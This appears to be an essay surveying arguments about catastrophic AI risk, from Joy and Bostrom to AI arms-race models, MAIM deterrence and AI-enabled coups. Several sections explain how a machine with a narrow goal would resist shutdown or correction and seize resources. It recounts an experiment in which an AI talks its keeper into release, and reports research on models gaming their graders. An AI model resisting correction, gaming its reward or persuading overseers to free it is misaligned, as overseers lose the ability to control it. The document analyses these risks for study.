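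In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described a mousepox virus that Australian researchers accidentally created while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers soon published the work in the open literature.

Bostrom also ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to build than a defence against it. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth and engineered germs fifth. Accidents with replicators came sixth, because engineers could guard against them, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in the wild. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, and it now looks too weighted towards nanotechnology. Joy had thought the breakthrough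 to molecular manufacturing quite likely within twenty years, but it hadn't come by 2026.

Joy's essay does not give his own estimate of the odds of extinction, although some writers credit him with one. The Futurist's *Exploring the 'Singularity'* (2003), for example, reports that he gave humanity a 30% to 50% chance of going extinct around 2030. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". The 50% seems to come from misreading Kurzweil's optimistic remark as a risk of extinction. Joy attached no date to either figure, and Leslie's covered the next five centuries.

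### Relinquishment and its critics

Joy considered two ways to escape these dangers and rejected both. He argued that settling other planets would leave most people behind, and that the settlers might face the same dangers there. He also thought defensive shields might be as harmful as the weapons they were meant to stop. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, for example, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself.

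Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice: giving up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had recognised that these weapons took great effort to create but could then be copied easily by others. Joy admitted that commercial research would be much harder to police. Policing it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

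The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The danger Joy described comes from whoever doesn't give up a weapon, even though a country may well be safer for giving one up.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real, and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technology impossible. But he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from miniaturisation across many industries, so there was no single project to stop, and that a ban would leave the research to less responsible people working underground. In his reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, Max More called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought that enforcing it would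 create a dystopia.

Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Researchers would agree not to build machines that could replicate in the natural environment, and any replicator would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer. He took some comfort from the history of computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he expected people to respond far more strongly to a replicator that could. This comparison leaves out that defences against computer viruses improve because programmers study each outbreak and then repair the software. The same approach would work against a lethal replicator only if enough people survived the first outbreak to carry it out.

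In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Paul Duguid, a consultant there, objected that Joy looked at technology without looking at society (Brown and Duguid, 2000). In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Consumers were starting to do the same to genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the later ones trivial. They also pointed out that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) acknowledged that self-replication posed a profound challenge, but still thought that technological prophecy made threats look too large and solutions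 too small.

Their argument works best for technologies that need public cooperation, such as electric power, where a company needs permits and customers. It works less well for a terrorist with a virus, who needs neither. They were also wrong to rely on the weakness of AI. In 2000 they thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine that could learn and use language like a five-year-old, but language models have since made that reassurance obsolete.

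### Losing to better competitors

Machines could also displace people without anyone misusing them. In a passage Joy quoted from *Robot*, Moravec wrote that after the Panama isthmus joined North and South America, northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot companies would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

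Moravec's economic argument is stronger than his natural history. About a hundred species of opossum still live in South America, and the continent's large marsupial-like predators seem to have declined before most of their northern rivals arrived. But people could be priced out even if the robots were not hostile. If a machine can do a person's job for less than it costs to feed that person, people can no longer live on wages, while demand from the machines raises the price of land and energy. People who own land or shares can hold out longer, but everyone else depends on the taxes and pensions Moravec proposed.

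People might also hand over control voluntarily. Joy found this argument in a passage quoted in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and was shocked to learn that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better. Eventually society would become too complex for people to run, and switching off the machines would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, it would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's work. Joy considered the murders criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Each transfer of control would make sense to the people making it, so there may never be an obvious moment to stop.

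Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than people would dominate people. The book describes a possible 2050 in which machines rule and use people as labour. His answer was to join the machines. The Futurist described his early experiments, in which he had microchips implanted in his body so that computers could follow his movements and open doors as he approached.

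Warwick infers too quickly that machines able to dominate humans would want to. A machine need not share the drives that evolved in humans, as Yudkowsky argued about the abuse of power. Moravec's version avoids this objection. If robot companies compete, the ones that take the most resources will grow, whether or not any machine wants to dominate anybody.

### A war over whether to build them

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who had spent years trying to build artificial brains, thought a disastrous war might break out before godlike machines were built. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects", and thought they might be trillions of trillions of times as capable as a person. He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build them. "Cosmists" would consider building them humanity's highest purpose, "Terrans" would consider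 the risk of extinction intolerable, and "Cyborgists" would want to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their own brains.

De Garis thought the two main camps would find no compromise, because nobody could guarantee how artilects would treat people. The Terrans would conclude that killing millions of Cosmists was better than risking everyone's lives. They would also have to attack before the machines became too powerful to stop. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He expected a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons to kill billions of people, which he called "gigadeath". He still sided with the Cosmists, though with serious doubts.

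He based the number of deaths partly on the rising toll of major wars since the early nineteenth century. That trend rests on only a few wars, and none since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also assumed that each camp would have an army. In 2026, people who disagree about superintelligence live in the same countries, often work in the same industry, and mostly fight through legislation and the courts. Rival states do have armies, so the incentive to strike early is more plausible between them.

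### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

The last danger comes from a machine that does what its makers specified. In the standard example around 2000, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. Yudkowsky described this example in *Creating Friendly AI* and recalled hearing a version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

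1. People want a proof because somebody will read it, use it or enjoy it. They don't want it enough to kill six billion people.
2. The builders make finding the proof the machine's only ultimate goal, and leave out everything else they care about.
3. The machine therefore judges each plan only by how likely it is to produce a proof.
4. More computing power makes a proof at least slightly more likely, and more matter makes more computing power.
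5. People might switch the machine off or change its goal, which would make a proof less likely, so it has a reason to stop them.
6. If it is powerful enough, it stops them and uses their atoms along with everything else.

The argument works even if the extra computers are almost useless. Suppose the machine has a 99.9% chance of finding a proof with the hardware it has, and a 99.99% chance if it first dismantles the solar system. A person would say that the second plan destroys everything for almost no gain. But if the machine scores a plan only by P, the probability of a proof, the second plan scores higher by 0.0009. If the score were P − cH, where H is the harm to people and c is its weight, almost any sensible weight would reverse the choice, but the builders have in effect set c to zero.

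A proof is at least a goal that a machine can finish, and Yudkowsky noted that the machine would then have no reason to keep itself running. The danger therefore lies in the search for the proof and perhaps in endless checking. He called intermediate aims such as gaining power or resources "convergent subgoals", because they help with many different final goals. In 2001 he didn't consider them a fatal problem, because a machine pursues an intermediate aim only to serve its final goals, and one that cared about people would drop any plan that hurt them.

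He saw two ways the catastrophe could still happen. A machine with good goals might fail to think far enough ahead. Simple checks could help, such as adding up how many grams of matter a plan would affect and thinking harder about plans that would affect a lot. Or the builders might make the proof the machine's only goal, which he dismissed as "sheer gibbering stupidity". He also expected plenty of warning, because researchers would first see many harmless mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory.

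Bostrom included the example in his 2002 list. The following year, his *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* replaced the proof with making paperclips, a goal with no natural end. A machine whose only goal was to make as many as possible would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into factories. It would also resist any change to its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom presented this stability as good news, since a machine that began with friendly goals would try to keep them, but it also means the builders may get only one attempt at setting those goals.

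Bostrom doubted that people could keep a superintelligence safely locked up, even if it could communicate only through text, because it might persuade someone to release it. He cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky played the AI in online conversations and talked the other person into letting him out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so others can't tell what persuaded them. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to arrive before molecular manufacturing, though he urged great care in building superintelligence.

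In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later divided such failures into types. One is "perverse instantiation", in which a machine carries out a seemingly harmless goal in a way its programmers would hate, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains it. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces. Bostrom classed the Riemann example as "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine turns huge amounts of matter into equipment for its goal.

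### The proof of November 2026

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI, Claude. A computer checked every step of the proof, and the work caused no planetary catastrophe. Alpöge worked at Anthropic, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026).

Existing computers were enough to solve the problem. This refutes the most literal reading of the story, in which any machine able to solve it would first have to seize enormous resources. The result also shows that people can give an AI a very hard problem without making the answer its only goal. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and Claude's makers had trained it to weigh several aims, including not undermining human oversight. This fits Yudkowsky's assumption in 2001 that a sensible project would treat the proof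 as one request among many.

The proof is much weaker evidence about a machine that has a single goal and the power to take over. The original argument depended mainly on those two conditions, and the proof came about without either. Claude could not have converted the solar system whatever it wanted, so the fact that it didn't is no evidence that its goals are safe. The Riemann hypothesis was also only an example, since the same reasoning applies to any goal that more resources would help to achieve.

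### How speed changes the dangers

A hard takeoff would make most of these dangers worse, but none of them strictly requires one.

| Danger | What it does require | What a hard takeoff would change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harmful knowledge that small groups can use | New weapons could arrive before defences |
| Displacement | Machines that do most work more cheaply than people | No time to set up taxes and pensions |
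| War over building machines | Two organised sides that see the machines coming | A first strike would seem more urgent, or come too late |
| Badly specified goal | A machine that people can't stop or correct | Fewer chances to find the error in a weaker machine |

Unlike the other pessimistic scenarios, De Garis's war needs time, because people have to notice what is coming, choose sides and build up forces. A takeoff that came without warning and lasted a few days could be over before any war began. Fear of such a takeoff could still start a war, since a side that expected to have only days to respond would be tempted to attack much earlier.

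The speed of the transition matters most when a machine has a badly specified goal. Bostrom thought the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years", and that the first superintelligence might have no rival. The harmless laboratory mistakes Yudkowsky wrote about are useful only if researchers have time to learn from them. A slow takeoff gives them that time, but they might still miss a fault that shows only when a machine has real power, or society might become so dependent on the machines, as Kaczynski described, that nobody dares to switch them off.

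### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Before 2001, Yudkowsky valued greater intelligence for its own sake and expected a superintelligence to work out what was worth doing. *Creating Friendly AI* already abandons much of that hope, stating in its glossary that facts which would persuade every possible mind to adopt the same goal probably don't exist. But Yudkowsky still thought programmers could supply good goals with modest extra work.

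By 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about his earlier plans with horror. He had been ready to build a mind that he didn't understand well enough, and he now thought that succeeding could have destroyed the world. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a 2021 online conversation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), he said he could see "no obvious winnable position". Another participant suggested that the real difficulty was getting humanity to cooperate. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical, given any level of cooperation one could plausibly expect. Bostrom had grown gloomier too. Miles reported in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that Bostrom considered catastrophe the more likely outcome as things stood.

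In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it, and so can't choose its goals precisely. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful may end up with a goal that only resembled helpfulness during training. An AI could therefore have the wrong goal even if its builders specified the right one, which the builders in the Riemann story failed to do.

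The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can produce unexpected goals. It does not support the near-certainty of the book's title, because developers can inspect an AI system and correct particular mistakes, though imperfectly, and nothing like that happened during human evolution.

The book's remedy is an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of advanced AI chips. In 2001 Yudkowsky had rejected Joy's relinquishment because he thought humanity couldn't act together to enforce it. Joy had warned that dangerous new technologies would need only knowledge, not scarce materials such as uranium. AI turned out to be easier to police in one respect, because training the strongest models takes large numbers of chips that only a few factories can make. Enforcement might still be dangerous. In a 2023 article for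 *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, which is close to the Terrans' reasoning in de Garis's book.

### Evidence from current models

Researchers can now test whether training gives a model goals that its developers didn't intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that the grader awarding the score wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

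This is a small laboratory example of the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The developers used the score to encourage good work, but the model learned to pursue a high score more than good work. However, pleasing a grader is very far from seizing power, the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs themselves, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. A capable enough model of this kind might get the highest score by taking control of the grading.

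In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone would ever trust such a system with important decisions, because it would first have to work reliably on less important ones. A machine that took instructions absurdly literally would fail these early tests. This is a good answer to the paperclip story, but it is less reassuring about a model that has learned to please its examiners, because that model would pass the tests. However, Christiano's figure of three years is also a judgement, and we can't infer from the experiment on o3 how soon a model might be able to take over.

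In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models having the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. Limited capability will stop protecting people as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

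## How superhuman machines could upset the balance of power

De Garis imagined a war between people who wanted godlike machines and people who didn't. Eight years earlier, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had worried about a war between countries that acquired advanced machines at about the same time. His 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, contains an early use of the term "artificial general intelligence". He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any part of industry or war. It would not have to be conscious. On the extropians list in 1999, Yudkowsky called the paper the "only halfway sane analysis" of the subject he had seen.

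### Cheap arsenals and nervous equals

Gubrud began by arguing that the need for people limits the size of armies. Most countries have enough raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history, but the people who would have to build and use it get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight. Once machines could do all the work, a government could enlarge its forces quickly and cheaply while demanding little of its people.

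Gubrud thought that molecular manufacturing might let self-copying machines double in number every fifteen minutes, which would make rivalry between rough equals much more dangerous. At that rate, a one-hour head start would give a country about sixteen times its rival's forces, and even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful first strike. The build-up would slow only when both sides ran short of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. Two countries with equal resources would then draw level again, so the side that started first would have a strong reason to strike before its rival caught up.

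Rivals would not be safe even if their forces became equal. Their forces would mingle in the oceans and in space, and as the number of weapons grew, opposing weapons would be closer together, leaving less time to react. An attacker that struck everywhere at once could do great damage before the victim's orders reached its weapons. Gubrud expected both the real balance of power and people's beliefs about it to shift "dramatically and abruptly".

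He thought advanced AI would create the same dilemmas even without molecular manufacturing, since a fully automated industry can also reproduce itself. This is the part of his argument that still matters in 2026. But ordinary factories take months or years to build more factories. That gives a rival time to notice and respond, so there is much less pressure to strike first than in his fifteen-minute example.

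Gubrud thought it unlikely that any one country would gain a decisive lead, because researchers and companies in many countries were developing the underlying technology. Being early would be expensive, but the cost would fall steeply as technology in general improved, so even a huge budget might buy an advantage of only a few years. He expected nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks until the new weapons were highly refined, and he doubted that democratic politicians would have the nerve to launch an unprovoked attack on a large country. But even if no country ever gained a decisive lead, governments would fear that a rival might, and he considered this fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

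### One power at the top

Yudkowsky's Sysop depends on the opposite expectation, that the first superintelligence would get too far ahead for anyone to compete with. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave this kind of outcome a more general name, a singleton, which he defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence whose subjects hardly notice it. A moral code would also count if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

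Bostrom cites Gubrud's paper on the danger of arms races and presents a singleton as a way to end them. As with the Sysop, the main disadvantage is that nobody could correct a bad singleton. When a country is badly governed, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it and its reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

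Bostrom thought that a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because of a long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence, because political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires dissolved. He also argued, more relevantly to AI, that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular manufacturing could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Whether that could happen depends on how much of an advantage a lead gives.

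### What a lead is worth

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, compared AI with nuclear weapons in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009). Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then explained why a short lead in AI might matter more than a long one in other military technology. If one state began an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals, much faster research might put it many generations of weapons ahead by the time theirs began. That lead would be far more likely than a single generation's advantage to let it safely disarm a nuclear power. By contrast, they did not expect drones and other automated weapons to upset the balance between leading powers, because a country slightly behind can defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

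A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the capability of two competitors doubles every d months, and one of them is L months behind. At time t the leader has reached 2^(t/d) and the follower 2^((t − L)/d), so

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
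| 6 months | 1.12 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 1.26 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | about 17 million times |

A follower that stays six months behind can therefore go from a small disadvantage to a hopeless one, because progress speeds up for both sides. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons, the length of task an AI can do, were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lead would let the leader's AI do tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower's, although task length does not measure military power.

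The formula assumes both sides grow at the same rate. If they start level but only one side's machines improve themselves, their growth rates could differ widely. If that side's capability doubles every month while the other's doubles every year, it will be about 45 times as capable as the other after six months and about 2,000 times as capable after twelve. But a follower with more chips and engineers could grow faster than the leader and overtake it.

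It also assumes that nothing leaks. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Shulman and Armstrong note how much espionage helped. If spies can steal each new AI model within a month, the leader's lead in models is at most one month. With monthly doubling, that reduces the advantage from 64 times to 2 times, provided that the thieves have enough computers to run what they stole. Distillation also leaks a model's abilities, but more slowly and less completely.

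The last assumption is that capability turns into military force. Suppose research capability doubles every month but the output of weapons factories doubles only every year. A side with a six-month lead then has 64 times its rival's research capability but makes only 1.4 times as many weapons. Better designs might make up for small numbers. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) include "quantity versus quality" among the four military competitions they examine in a report on AI and warfare. Another is cyber attack against cyber defence. A lead should turn into force fastest there, because copying a program requires no factory.

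To upset the balance of power, a country with a large advantage must also be willing to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not go to war to remain the only one. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an intelligence explosion could let a country defend a monopoly with much less money and far fewer deaths. A government would then be more tempted to do so, but it might still decide not to.

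### Cutting corners to stay ahead

A race can also make the machines themselves more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than willingness to take risks does.

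Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

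se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the result is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 1, two bitter enemies choose s = 1/2, which gives an even chance of disaster. With five such teams, the risk is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 1, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

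| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually increase the risk. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities also increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A large lead therefore makes the leader more careful with its AI, even though it may frighten everyone else.

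Nobody has measured μ or e for a real race, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of each effect. The model also assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking. If they underestimate it, they will take fewer safety precautions than the formula predicts. They will take more if second place is still worth having, because that lowers e.

The finding about knowledge matters because many proposals for avoiding war rely on openness. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem,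 since competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. The two are concerned with different accidents, and openness could prevent a war started by misjudgement while still pushing developers to release a machine they haven't tested properly.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon disputes that a lead in AI would give one country command over the others. A nuclear-armed country is dangerous to invade as long as it can destroy some of the attacker's cities. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI-driven economic boom would not change that. To escape nuclear deterrence, a country would have to destroy all its opponent's weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving.

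A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. This would take thousands of uncertain steps, and no one can rehearse the whole operation. If it had 5,000 independent steps and each had a 99.99% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 61%. Decoys would lower that chance. Backup systems would raise it, but the attacker could not be sure by how much.

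A perfect missile defence would also leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon points out that smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders, and that a desperate government could try the same with small nuclear bombs. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Even a superintelligence could not predict some plans, such as an attack whose route a general chooses by tossing a coin in private.

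Gubrud had imagined ways around several of these obstacles, including shelters for a whole population, interceptors in almost any number and insect-sized machines that could creep into a rival's territory and disable its weapons. Fearon's general answer is that the threatened country would adapt, which is convincing if it has years to do so. Submarines and isolated command systems already exist, but building new torpedoes or hiding bombs abroad takes time, and a country wouldn't have that time if its rival made decades of progress in a few months. Fearon also objects that people can't usefully discuss policy once they credit AI with any power that physics permits. He is right, but that doesn't make such powers impossible.

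Even if Fearon is right about deterrence, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the collection that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government that expects to lose its deterrent next month has the same motive to attack whether or not it is right. Gubrud made the same point about fear, but he was writing about self-copying machines rather than data centres. Fearon worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, against which a nuclear arsenal is little help.

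### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear to keep the peace, through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres if these failed. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human researchers, because this might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

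The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to sabotage a machine before anyone can use it, not to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a saboteur can therefore succeed without the victim ever learning who did it. They also think sabotage is feasible because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

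Critics doubt that states could carry out the plan well. States would need to know how far a rival has got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal admits. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the AIs inside are working on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that the threat might not deter anyone. A state that ignores it risks losing only the project it would have given up by obeying, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down and reveal the state's intentions.

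If developers made their systems very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns would be dangerously unstable. The essay also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. Wildeford is also sceptical of deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and with Oscar Delaney has questioned whether one state could get a decisive advantage at all, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. As the table above shows, a lead of months means little at the speeds measured so far, but it could mean a great deal during a recursion.

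MAIM's usefulness depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff. David Abecassis has objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to attack before the recursion began, on much weaker evidence. If the takeoff lasted many years, leads would grow slowly, and a rival that attacked would risk war to prevent a fairly small disadvantage. The threat makes most sense for a takeoff of some months, which is long enough for rivals to notice but too short for them to catch up. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* relates the plan to Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres that break an international agreement. Both plans work only if outsiders can recognise that a project has become dangerous while they can still stop it.

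Others recommend preparing for the possibility that a rival gets advanced AI first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an opponent's new weapons, whoever gets there first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that countries also compete over how well they cope with AI accidents and misuse, so a country that was not first to advanced AI could still take the lead later. This advice depends on the country that comes second staying independent long enough to benefit. That is plausible if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but unrealistic if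 Bostrom is right about the first superintelligence.

### When a company is ahead

Shulman and Armstrong wrote mainly about governments. An early commenter on their 2011 summary asked whether a race between corporations was also worth considering. It was, because by 2026 companies owned the strongest known AI systems.

A company with a large lead still has no army, and its data centres need electricity, land and the permission of a government that could seize them. Its leaders could become extremely rich and influential without ruling anyone. To take power, they would have to work through the state or overthrow it.

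Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They warn that the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military officer could create a workforce of AIs loyal to one person. The loyalty might be hard to detect, and the AIs might control robots and drones. Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups have failed because they refused. Gubrud had noticed that automation would remove people's power to resist a futile war, and it would also remove their power to resist a coup.

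To seize power, someone inside an AI company or government needs a lead only over their own society. In the formula, L is then the time between training a model and releasing it or, if the model stays secret, the time until somebody else builds one as good. Nuclear weapons don't prevent this, since they deter foreign invaders. A country might therefore win the international race, or be safe from the consequences of losing it, and still be taken over by a few of its own citizens. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among the problems that could arrive in quick succession if AI produces a century of technological progress in a few years.

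### The cryptography findings

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had used their AI models to discover weaknesses in cryptography and had told the US government, which considered the knowledge strategically important. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digg (December 2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement* of 5 December, the companies announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to prevent the use of their models to develop new attacks.

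Knowledge of this kind can give its holder a lead without a factory. Whoever can break a widely used code before others know it is weak can read secrets and perhaps forge messages. The advantage disappears once the users change their codes or a rival finds the same flaw. Writing in December 2026, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. In terms of the calculation, she expects L to be short.

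Bostrom had suggested that wider use of cryptography might make a strongly centralised singleton harder to form, and AI that breaks codes would weaken that obstacle. Such AI could also threaten the encryption that Fearon partly relied on to keep nuclear commands secure, but he combined it with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If they use each code once and keep it secret, no mathematical discovery can break it.

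The companies made the discoveries, and the government agency made a request. The public record does not show that the agency could have given an order. A government that believed a decisive advantage was at stake would probably do more than make a request.

### An accord and a proposed ban

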